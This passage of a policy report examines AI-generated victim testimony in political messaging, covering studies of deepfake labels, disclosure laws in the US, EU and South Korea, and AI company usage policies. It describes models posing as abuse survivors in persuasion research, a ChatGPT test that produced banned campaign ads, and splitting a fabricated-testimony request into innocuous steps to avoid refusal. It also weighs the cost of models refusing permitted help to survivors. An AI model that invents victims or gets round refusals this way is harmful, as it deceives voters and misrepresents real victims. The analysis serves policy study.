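| Influencer, real actor | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group for the official's video, the figure was 10.4 percent. The specific warning roughly halved the share of people who relied on the deepfake, but that share was still more than four times as high as among people who had not heard the confession. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the specific warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

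Each group had only 34 to 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A bigger problem is that Carter was fictional. Some participants may have treated the deepfake as part of a story they had been asked to judge, just as most viewers of a crime film consider the murderer guilty even though the film is made up. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, although nothing in the participants' explanations suggested it. Voters judging a real senator would not face this confusion.

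Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested something closer to victim testimony, a deepfake of an accuser. They ran two experiments in the United Kingdom with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, including a statement on the victim's injuries and her young children. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman tells a podcast that she saw a local politician, Christian Whittaker, at the wheel. The warning went further than most labels by calling the video a deepfake whose content was "likely to be false" and staying on the screen for at least five seconds.

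The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but people who read it still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect the video had when it introduced her as a doctor and carried no warning.

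Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep using a retracted accusation because they have no one else to blame. The same lack of an alternative makes invented events hard to correct. An invented victim who blames a named opponent could therefore damage that opponent even if the testimony is accurately labeled.

In the same experiments, the witness persuaded people more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, which is some evidence against the idea that audiences discount outsiders. The Indian accent may have helped because British listeners were less likely to notice flaws in a synthetic voice with a less familiar accent. If so, fabricated testimony might arouse less suspicion when the supposed victim is a refugee than when she is a neighbour.

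A correction can also change what people believe without changing how they feel. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, with or without a fact-check, but that is much less reassuring when a deepfake appears the weekend before a vote.

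### What the label tells people

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how the labels are worded. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing images that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as AI-generated and misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23, though the gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the largest drop, 0.34, came from labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading.

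All of these effects are modest, and the differences make sense because "AI-Generated" describes how someone made a picture, leaving viewers to work out whether the event happened. Labels that described only the use of AI also did little to reduce people's stated willingness to share or like a post. If a campaign relies on supporters to spread a victim's story, such a label may barely reduce the story's reach.

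Labels can also make people doubt real survivors. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people trust and share them less even when they were true, because readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. A milder label might not help much. In the second experiment, labelling an image "edited or digitally altered" lowered belief by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.18 for labelling it AI-generated. Those images were misleading, so the study does not show how labels affect belief in an honest account. But a survivor whose face has been replaced by software would be better served by a caption explaining that her face was changed and the words are her own.

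In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general warning about deepfakes made people less sure of the official's guilt, even when the video was real, but no more likely to think that the video in front of them was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings because these warnings spread doubt without identifying anything false.

### Whether anyone notices, and when

A label has no effect on people who don't notice it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4, which was labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. In the first experiment, the label had no reliable effect, and readers preferred the AI's advice whatever the label. But 288 of 931 participants could not correctly recall what the instructions had told them about the author. The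 researchers excluded them, and suspected that the label had not been noticeable enough even for the rest.

In the second experiment, the researchers repeated the label on every page with a small picture of a person or a robot. This time advice with the AI label scored lower than advice with the human label for overall quality (3.60 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and for emotional empathy (3.08 compared with 3.41), which they measured by asking whether the author seemed to have had "similar emotions or situations." The label had no reliable effect on whether the author seemed to recognise the reader's feelings or to care about them.

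Labels did affect how people judged advice, so the summary that they made no difference is only partly right. People who could not miss the label rated the author lower for not having lived through anything, but still thought that the author understood. Advice can be good without experience behind it, which may be why the penalty was small, but victim testimony has little to offer besides experience.

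Campaign ads give viewers far less help than these experiments did. Participants in the warning studies saw the notice before the video, with nothing else on the screen. The notice in the Paxton ad appeared after 20 seconds, and The Shotline's cloned voices spoke several sentences before mentioning AI. By then a listener may already have pictured the events. Many people watch online video while doing something else and may miss the notice.

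Learning late that AI was involved can also anger people. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, AI turned 2,480 residents' comments on a contentious plan to redraw school boundaries into 124 first-person stories with links to the original quotations. Some experiment participants were upset to discover that AI had written the stories they had just read, but families in the school district that used the system broadly accepted it. Residents understood that nobody could read everything their neighbours had written, which gave them a reason to excuse the AI that the experiment participants lacked. As with the charities, people tolerated AI more readily when they could see its purpose.

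### How much might be left

These studies allow a rough range for the effect of a labelled testimonial. The earlier middle estimate for a single unlabelled testimonial was 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, straight after viewing, among people who watch and believe it. The table applies three results to that estimate. The middle row uses guilt ratings from Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, in which the deepfake raised the average rating by 2.43 points on a seven-point scale without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning.

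| If the label works as it did on | Share of the effect left | Support gained (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy arguments (Gallegos and colleagues) | About 100% | 6.5 |
| A deepfake confession (Clark and Lewandowsky) | 37% | 2.4 |
| Fundraising letters (Niu and colleagues) | About 0% | 0 |

None of the three is a good match, and the right row probably depends on what the testimony adds. If a generated girl describes a forced marriage in a country where everyone accepts that forced marriages happen, she makes a known problem vivid, and a label removes little that viewers relied on. If a generated shopkeeper describes looting that nobody else has reported, the audience's belief in the looting depends on her testimony. A clear label ought to remove most of that belief, though the deepfake experiments suggest some would remain.

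### What researchers have not tested

No published experiment appears to have tested how labelling a synthetic victim in a political message affects support for a policy. The closest in subject is a 2023 study by Haoran Chu and Hang Lu, described in the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives*. It examined how audiences respond to deepfake "resurrections" of dead people in messages on issues such as drunk driving and domestic violence. Few people campaign in favour of drunk driving or domestic violence, whereas a gun control bill has opponents who would use a label as a reason to dismiss the speaker.

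Researchers have not compared labels for the different forms of testimony. "His parents wrote these words and AI recreated his voice" and "This woman does not exist" are both accurate disclosures, but they give viewers different information. The wording may matter most for recreated victims, given how Judge Lang responded to the Pelkey video.

It is also unclear how long a label's effect lasts, because participants in the warning experiments answered questions within minutes. If people forget a story's source sooner than its content, a viewer might recall the shopkeeper's account a month later but not the notice beneath it.

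The effect of labels on unlabelled content may be the hardest to measure. Spearing and colleagues point to studies in which labelling some misleading posts led people to assume that the rest were accurate, and to others in which AI warnings reduced trust in true and false information alike. About a quarter of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms carried a disclaimer. Labels could help campaigns that omit them, if viewers become more likely to trust an invented widow in an unlabelled ad, or they could harm real widows, if viewers become suspicious of all such testimony.

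## Which disclosure rules apply

Most of the United States does not legally require campaigns to label AI-generated victims, so viewers who assume it does will trust unlabelled testimony more than they should. Lawmakers wrote most American rules to protect politicians from opponents who fake their words, and these rules usually do not cover a victim who is not running for office. European rules cover more, but they mainly concern how content was made and who paid to circulate it, not whether the person testifying exists.

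Whether a rule covers a synthetic victim depends on whom it protects, what triggers it, when it applies and who can enforce it.

### State election laws

At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A later list, the *Tracker* from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (updated October 21, 2026), includes enacted laws in 33 states, although a court struck down Hawaii's law, and Massachusetts's expired in February 2025. Five of the 33 (Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont) passed their first such law in 2026.

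In most of these states, the law requires a label only when an ad shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened. According to FiftyPlusOne, many of the laws apply only if the maker intends to harm a candidate, and often only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. Public Citizen, which helped write several of them, defines an election deepfake as a fake of a candidate. So if an AI-generated mother blames a real senator for her son's death, the ad can fall outside these laws entirely, because it doesn't fake the senator.

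The laws differ on who has to appear in the material:

| Law | Who has to appear | What it requires or forbids | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | A real person, on video | Forbids deceptive videos in the 30 days before an election | In force |
| California AB 2355 | Nobody in particular | Political committees must label ads that AI generated or substantially altered | In force |
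| California AB 2839 | Candidates, officials or voting equipment | Forbade deceptive content likely to do harm | A judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Any individual | Forbade deceptive election ads without a prescribed disclaimer | A judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | A candidate | Forbids using AI to misrepresent the candidate's position | A judge has blocked it for two plaintiffs |

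AB 2355 is the most useful of these rules against an invented victim because it applies regardless of what the AI depicts. WashU Law's guide *Political Media* quotes the required sentence: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." But viewers cannot tell from that sentence whether the victim exists. Michigan's law also generally requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content.

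Texas has the best-known time limit. TCPAWorld's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) reproduces the 2019 provision, which makes it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and have it published within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maker must intend to deceive, and the video must appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The law therefore does not cover a cloned voice on the telephone or a video of an invented shopkeeper. It could cover a video in which a murdered woman endorses a candidate, if its maker meant viewers to believe it was real.

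For the 2026 midterms, the Texas window for restricting political deepfakes opened on October 4. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* describes an 85-second ad from March in which an AI version of the candidate read his old posts and added approving remarks of its own. The ad was legal in Texas because the election was almost eight months away. An AI-generated victim testimonial released in September would also be legal, and viewers might still be sharing it in November. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a bill to require disclosure in political ads that use AI passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate.

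Candidates also do most of the enforcing. Michigan's law has produced one case, which a state Senate candidate brought over a false portrayal (Jackson, 2026, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*). In Montana, the Commissioner of Political Practices began to investigate after three candidates complained. Candidates have lawyers, staff who watch their opponents' ads and a strong reason to complain before polling day. The family of a recreated victim may have none of these, and if the victim is invented, there is no family to complain.

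### What the courts have struck down

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling reason for the law and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. Between August 2025 and September 2026, federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana applied this test to laws on AI in elections, and the state lost each time.

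The fullest reasoning is in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged California's AB 2839. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocalls. But he considered the law viewpoint discrimination because it punished false material that harmed a candidate and not fakes that flattered one. It also let anyone who received a deceptive video sue, even if the video had not harmed them.

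Mendez thought California had other options, since people harmed by a deepfake can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and the state could fund public education or rely on fact-checkers. He also rejected the label that the law required on parody because, at the prescribed size, it would have filled the whole screen in many videos. Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a separate California law that put duties on online platforms. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* reports that he based that ruling on federal rules for platforms and gave no opinion on the free speech arguments.

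Hawaii's law came closer to protecting victims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a legal blog, quotes its text, which covered false depictions of any "individual" in ads about candidates or ballot questions. The law would probably have covered an ad in which a dead child's cloned voice asked people to vote for a gun control measure. Audio ads needed a spoken disclaimer at the beginning and the end, so The Shotline's practice of mentioning AI after several sentences would not have been enough. Makers who altered existing recordings also had to say where the originals came from.

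On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down. It punished people for risking harm to a candidate or a change in voters' behaviour, without requiring proof of either, and she found this standard too vague and too broad. She agreed with the plaintiffs that the state could use education and replies to false material instead. She also considered narrower alternatives, such as letting only candidates sue, and only when unprotected false speech had actually harmed them. Mendez had suggested the same change in California.

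The judges' suggestions would make the laws easier to defend but less relevant to victim testimony. A legislature that followed them would protect candidates from lies about themselves and voters from lies about where and when to vote, but it would have no rule against inventing a witness.

The Montana case concerned flyers on which a political committee had used synthetic media to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's AI campaign ad law was probably unconstitutional. Her order allowed the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, to run the ads they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026), but the state can still enforce the law against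 everyone else.

States have lost some court challenges to their laws, but not all. Minnesota bans unauthorised election deepfakes intended to injure a candidate or influence the result, even if they are labelled. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law while a challenge continued, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). Two months earlier, another judge had rejected an early attempt by the social media company X to defeat the law because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Neither decision settled whether the law is constitutional.

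### Congress, the FEC and the telephone

No federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Axios reported in June 2026 that some campaigns disclose it voluntarily and that Democrats wanted to make disclosure mandatory if they won Congress. The main bill of recent years, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, so it would not help a victim.

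The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, decided in September 2024 not to write a new rule on AI. It said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses. That ban covers campaigns that pretend to speak for a rival candidate or party, and people who raise money by pretending to act for one, so inventing an assault survivor does not by itself violate it.

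The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephone calls. In 2024 it planned to require political ads to disclose AI-generated content, but not to ban such content, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Axios reported two years later that disclosure was still voluntary.

The FCC has gone further with telephone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice," and the FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that AI-generated voices count as artificial. It issued the ruling on February 8, six days before The Shotline launched.

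A campaign needs a person's consent before it calls their mobile phone with an AI voice, but not before it calls a landline, according to the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*. Elias Law Group, a firm that advises campaigns, also tells clients that they can generally make AI robocalls to home landlines if they follow the other rules. A campaign could therefore legally call retired voters on their landlines without consent and play an AI-generated version of a murdered child's voice.

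The Shotline's defence relied on similar distinctions. SiliconANGLE's *AI deepfakes of mass shooting victims used to lobby Congress* (2024) explained that the ruling did not ban the calls because they were not auto-dialled and included a callback number. The article also mentioned landlines, but its wording leaves unclear whether the calls went to them.

If The Shotline called only the office landlines of members of Congress, its calls were probably lawful, because those lines are neither mobile phones nor home phones. The same would be true of a campaign that called those landlines with a child's voice it had recreated without asking the parents. Dialling by hand would not have made calls to mobile phones lawful without consent, because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts artificial voices whether or not a machine dials the number. FCC rules also require every artificial-voice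 message to include a callback number, but complying with that requirement does not exempt a caller from the others.

The same FCC rules require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. A message that opens with a dead boy introducing himself may not meet this requirement. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (September 2024) proposed that callers disclose AI voices on each call. It also proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to make calls, which would cover a survivor who cannot speak without it.

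### Europe and South Korea

The European Union has two laws that apply to synthetic victims. One is the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 50, since August 2, 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has to disclose clearly that the content is artificial, no later than when the audience first sees or hears it. A notice 20 seconds into an ad, as in the Paxton ad, would come too late. National authorities enforce the rule, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would have given the makers of existing AI generators more time to add machine-readable marks, but would not have changed the date for publishers of deepfakes.

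The AI Act has no election window and no list of protected politicians, so it covers far more than the American state laws. But it defines a deepfake as AI-made image, audio or video that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. An invented survivor resembles no existing person. A video of her describing looting in a real town, filmed in what looks like its main street, probably qualifies because of the street. If she speaks in front of a plain wall, a campaign's lawyer could argue that the video does not qualify. The definition also leaves open whether someone who has died counts as an existing person.

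The disclosure rule is weaker for text. AI-written text needs a disclosure only if its publisher aims to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it needs none if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could rely on that exception by having an employee read an invented survivor's story before publication and taking editorial responsibility for it.

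The other law is the EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 10, 2025. An ad must carry a label identifying it as political and disclose its sponsor, the election or legislation it concerns, the money spent and any targeting. Unlike most American state laws, the regulation covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections, so it would apply to a paid campaign like The Shotline. Voters could learn from these disclosures that a gun control group had paid for a victim's testimony, but not whether the victim was real. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply, but invented victims can still spread there in ordinary posts, which the regulation covers only if they are part of a political advertising operation.

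South Korea has a stricter rule. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, in force since January 2024, bans AI-made sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote. Outside that period, the material needs a label. The rule covers invented people, such as a fictional widow in a campaign video, as well as fakes of candidates. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. The rule does not cover plain text, and it probably does not cover a campaign for a new law outside an election.

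### Dead victims and fake customers

Some laws give people control over the use of their voice or face. A Montana law adopted in 2025, included in WashU Law's list of state AI laws, creates a property right in names, voices and likenesses. Such rights can continue after death, but the details vary by state. In California they last for 70 years, and heirs can sue a company that uses a dead person's voice without permission to sell something. California's statute protects people whose identity had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, which may not include a murdered fourth grader.

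California's law on the use of dead people's voices and likenesses does not require consent under its main provision when the use is in a political campaign. A soft drink company therefore needs the family's permission to use a dead person's voice in an advertisement, but a candidate may not need it for a campaign advertisement. Relatives usually cannot sue for defamation either, because American law does not recognise defamation of the dead. European data protection law covers only living people, though member states can make their own rules about the data of the dead.

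The American rule that best fits invented testimony is a consumer protection rule. Since October 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has banned consumer reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the person exists or had the experience described, which are two of the five questions that separate the forms of synthetic testimony. Companies that knowingly break the rule risk penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Since June 2026, New York has also required commercial advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers," AI-generated people who do not match any real performer.

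Neither rule covers a campaign that invents a victim to win votes. The FTC has authority over commerce, and courts treat an argument about a law or a candidate as political speech, which has much stronger constitutional protection than commercial advertising. The FTC's rule prohibits a company from inventing a customer to praise its home alarm, but not a political committee from inventing a burglary victim who wants longer prison sentences.

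### Three examples

The table applies these rules to three cases. In the first, parents authorise a clone of their dead child's voice, and supporters send its message to lawmakers' office phones. In the second, a campaign sends voters a text message from a fictional assault survivor. In the third, a committee runs a television ad in which an AI-generated girl tells a story drawn from several real cases, with a caption saying so. The rows for the EU and South Korea assume that the same events took place there.

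| Rule | Dead child's voice | Invented survivor, by text | Labelled composite on television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas deepfake crime | No, it is audio | No, there is no video and no real person | No, the girl is not a real person |
| California committee label | No, it is lobbying | Unclear for plain text | Yes |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | No, if only office landlines ring | No, there is no voice | No, it is not a call |
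| FTC rule on fake testimonials | No, it is not commercial | No, it is not commercial | No, it is not commercial |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Not if a person reviewed it and took responsibility | Probably |
| EU political advertising rules | Yes, if part of a paid campaign | Yes, if part of a paid campaign | Yes |
| South Korea, 90 days before a vote | Not clearly, it is lobbying | No, it is text | Yes, the ad is illegal if it looks real |

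In the first case, the parents face no legal trouble because they are the ones who would normally have a right to object. Election laws don't apply because the message asks legislators to pass a bill and doesn't support a candidate. If a sibling or the child's other parent objects, that is a private dispute over who controls the child's likeness, and it doesn't involve the officials who receive the calls.

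Almost no rules apply to the text message in the United States. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) points out that the FCC's ruling does not require consent for AI-written text. Texts sent with an autodialler do need consent, but the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* explains that an autodialler is equipment that can generate numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns usually text people from lists of registered voters, so they can avoid this definition. Nobody can sue over the survivor's likeness, because she is not a real person.

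There are two exceptions. If the message names an attacker, such as a rival candidate, that person can sue for defamation. A public figure normally struggles to prove that a speaker knew an accusation was false, but a campaign that made up the accuser plainly knew. The candidate would probably win, but only long after the election. If the message uses the survivor's story to ask for money, the campaign may also have committed fraud. If it only asks people to vote for tougher sentences, no American rule in the table clearly requires the campaign to admit that the survivor is fictional.

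The composite is the most honest of the three and is subject to the most rules. In California the committee has to add the standard sentence about AI, although its own caption already gives viewers far more information. In South Korea the ad would be illegal during the last 90 days before an election, even if it were fully labeled. American television stations can refuse a committee's ad, but federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's ad, so a station would have to run one even if it suspected the victim was invented.

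### Whether to close the gaps

Supporters of regulation usually worry about a fake that nobody can debunk in time. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Jackson that a nightmare scenario, in which AI trickery swings an election, remains possible in the 20 states without laws. She was talking about fakes of candidates, who can deny a false quotation within minutes and are easy for reporters to reach. The argument is stronger for fictional victims, because no real person exists who can deny the testimony.

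The alternatives that judges prefer also work less well for invented victims. Defamation and privacy suits require a real person whom the fake has injured. Fact-checkers can compare a candidate's words with a recording, but many real assaults leave no record. The state also could not publish a list of genuine victims, as the plaintiffs in Hawaii proposed for deceptive media.

FiftyPlusOne reports a survey of campaign consultants in which only 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. Yet most AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms carried no disclaimer, which suggests that consultants' opinions alone do not get ads labeled.

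The free speech case against a new law begins with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime, and held that false statements do not lose constitutional protection just because they are false. The government usually has to show some further harm, as it does in cases of fraud or defamation. Someone who falsely claims to be a victim is in much the same legal position as Alvarez.

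A separate objection to compulsory labels is that they force speakers to say something. Mendez held that even a purely factual disclosure must pass strict scrutiny if it interferes with political speech. California had compared its label to the notices that tell viewers who paid for an ad, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2010. Mendez rejected the comparison, partly because satirists work in a creative medium where a label would "kill the joke." That reason does not apply to an AI-generated widow grieving in a campaign ad, so a label on such testimony might fare somewhat better.

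Broad rules would also burden satirists and real victims. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the Hawaii decision as a victory for satire over an "overly broad" law. If a refugee uses AI to hide her face, a law that treats every AI alteration alike would put the same warning on her testimony as on a fabrication, and labels can lead people to doubt true accounts. Enforcement might be worse for her than the label, because an official investigating whether she is real would have to demand proof from her, and that official might belong to the party she is criticising.

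Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, prefers rules that apply regardless of the technology used. He argues that deceptive content is equally deceptive whether its maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor. This fits invented testimony well, since the girl in the 1990 incubator story gave hers without software. But a similar rule in Texas, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message, was held unconstitutional by a state appeals court in 2023. The rule was part of the election code section titled "True Source of Communication," which now also contains the deepfake crime.

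The most promising rule is probably a narrow one that bans knowingly presenting an invented person as a real witness in paid political advertising, without prescribing wording or type size. It would not apply to parody, labelled dramatisations or altered faces, but it would cover actors as well as AI. Regulators could limit the risk to survivors by asking the committee, rather than the witness, to show in confidence that she exists, and only after a specific complaint. The rule could still fail under *Alvarez*, because a state would have to prove that voters are harmed when a fictional victim persuades them.

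## Whether AI models should decline to write it

American law mostly lets a campaign invent a victim, but the company whose model writes the script can forbid it. Company rules apply outside election windows, in states without deepfake laws, and to text as well as video. They also avoid the First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains only governments. But each company sets its own rules, can change them at a few weeks' notice, and can enforce them only on its own products.

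### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

Both companies revised their rules in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation," along with political campaigning and lobbying. They also forbid using a person's image or voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity."

OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Its examples of banned material include "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters." It also bans campaign emails and texts tailored to particular groups, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. It allows helping someone draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the ban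 on scaled messaging on October 20, two weeks before the midterms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, bars users of its Claude models from impersonating real people or creating fake personas "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin." The ban exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." A new section on deceptive campaigns also covers fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered these rules in one place after state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

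Anthropic's separate section on elections protects candidates, officials, campaigns and news outlets from fabricated statements and does not mention victims, much like the American state laws. But the general ban on impersonation covers any real individual, including victims.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Words falsely attributed to a real victim | Banned | Banned |
| Invented victim presented as real | Banned | Banned |
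| A survivor's own speech | Allowed | Allowed |
| A survivor's true story, adapted into thousands of campaign emails | Banned | Allowed, if nothing about it deceives |
| Fiction | Not mentioned | Allowed, if clearly disclosed |

The main difference, shown in the fourth row, is that OpenAI restricts campaign material partly by its scale, while Anthropic restricts it by whether it deceives. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic's new policy drops an earlier ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting." In June 2024 Anthropic was much stricter and forbade users to advocate any "candidate, party, issue or position," which would have stopped a survivor from getting help with a speech for a new law. The *Usage Policy update* of August 2025 relaxed those restrictions because Anthropic had concluded that they also blocked legitimate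 uses.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's rules clearly settle whether parents may have a model write as their dead child. OpenAI requires users to get consent from anyone whose voice or image they use, which the dead cannot give, and does not mention relatives. Anthropic's 2024 rule banned misleading impersonation "without consent or legal right," but the current rule omits that phrase. A family's permission therefore no longer excuses a script that misleads its audience, though a script that openly names its author may be acceptable.

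Companies that generate voices and faces can check consent more directly, because customers bring them recordings or photographs of a particular person. Leibowicz and Cardona describe how three such companies worked in 2024. D-ID, which recreated victims of domestic violence, spoke to their immediate families and let them help write the scripts. Synthesia, which makes AI presenters, moderated videos when customers created them rather than leaving that to social media sites. Respeecher, a voice-cloning company, argued that a conspicuous label on a character's voice can spoil a film or play. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and their practices may have changed since.

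### Whether models follow the rules

A model may still write content that its developer bans. In an informal test, apparently from 2024, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to make personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, although OpenAI prohibited such ads. The models have changed since then.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a larger test of its own models. The company wrote 300 harmful election requests, such as demands for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. In longer simulated conversations, where the user built up step by step to an influence operation with fake personas, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent.

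A request for invented testimony can easily be spread over several steps. A user might ask for a short story about a mother whose son was murdered, then for a shorter version in the first person, and finally for a caption with the name of a real town. None of these requests looks harmful on its own. Anthropic's description of the tests does not mention victims, and the company both wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

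Usage figures do not settle the matter either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week and finds that about two in every 100,000 involved requests that broke the company's election rules. But an analyst may not recognise a request for a burglary victim's sad monologue as election abuse, and the people most likely to make such a request could hide its purpose.

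Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt that models would refuse to write such testimony. Hackenburg and colleagues' storytelling instruction in effect asked models to invent a person, and many models probably complied. Researchers in Zurich used models that posed as abuse survivors. But both teams gave their models special instructions, and newer models might refuse.

Researchers could audit models directly at little cost. They could send each model the same request for a victim's testimony in several versions, varying whether the user supplied a real statement and which cause the victim supported, then count refusals and any details the model made up. They should also check for political bias, for example by asking for a father's speech in favour of gun control and an otherwise identical one in favour of arming teachers. With 100 attempts at each version, the audit would reliably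 detect a gap in refusal rates of about 20 percentage points.

### The case for declining

First-person testimony relies on the authority of someone who was there, and if a campaign has no such witness, nobody can give a model that authority. The best counterargument is that speechwriters also write in other people's voices, but a politician reads the draft, changes it and takes responsibility for it. The comparison therefore supports writing testimony for a survivor who will deliver it herself, but not for a victim who will never see it.

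If a model should decline to write invented victim testimony, the reason is the harm to deceived voters and to real victims, not that the model would be lying. In the blog commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi explains that Anthropic treats lines a model speaks as a character as "performative assertions," which its honesty rules allow. By that standard, a model that writes a grieving mother's speech has not lied, even if a campaign later uses the speech to deceive voters.

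Real victims can also be misrepresented. When a model writes testimony for a named person, it fills gaps with what people in similar situations typically say. A woman whose brother was murdered may oppose the death penalty, but a script built from typical statements could have her demand it. She would then have to correct the campaign in public while grieving. The campaign could address this by sending her the draft for approval, as press officers often do, but the model can't check whether it did.

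The last argument concerns scale. A human writer who refuses stops one script, but a popular model that agrees will write testimony for every campaign that asks. A dishonest campaign can also use it to invent many witnesses quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes influence operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

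A company can detect mass-produced testimony more easily than a model can within one conversation, so monitoring accounts may work better against it than refusing individual drafts. This argument is convincing about volume, but a single false witness can do great damage, as Nayirah did. If a company sets its model to refuse too much, survivors also lose help everywhere the model is used, and the company's politics could influence whose victims get a hearing.

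### The cost of refusing everyone

A woman might have three minutes to tell a legislative committee about her assault in her second language, with only her phone to help her prepare, while the lobbyists who speak before her have communications staff. A model that refuses to write anything resembling victim testimony would protect the committee from a fabricated account, but it would also leave her less prepared than the other speakers.

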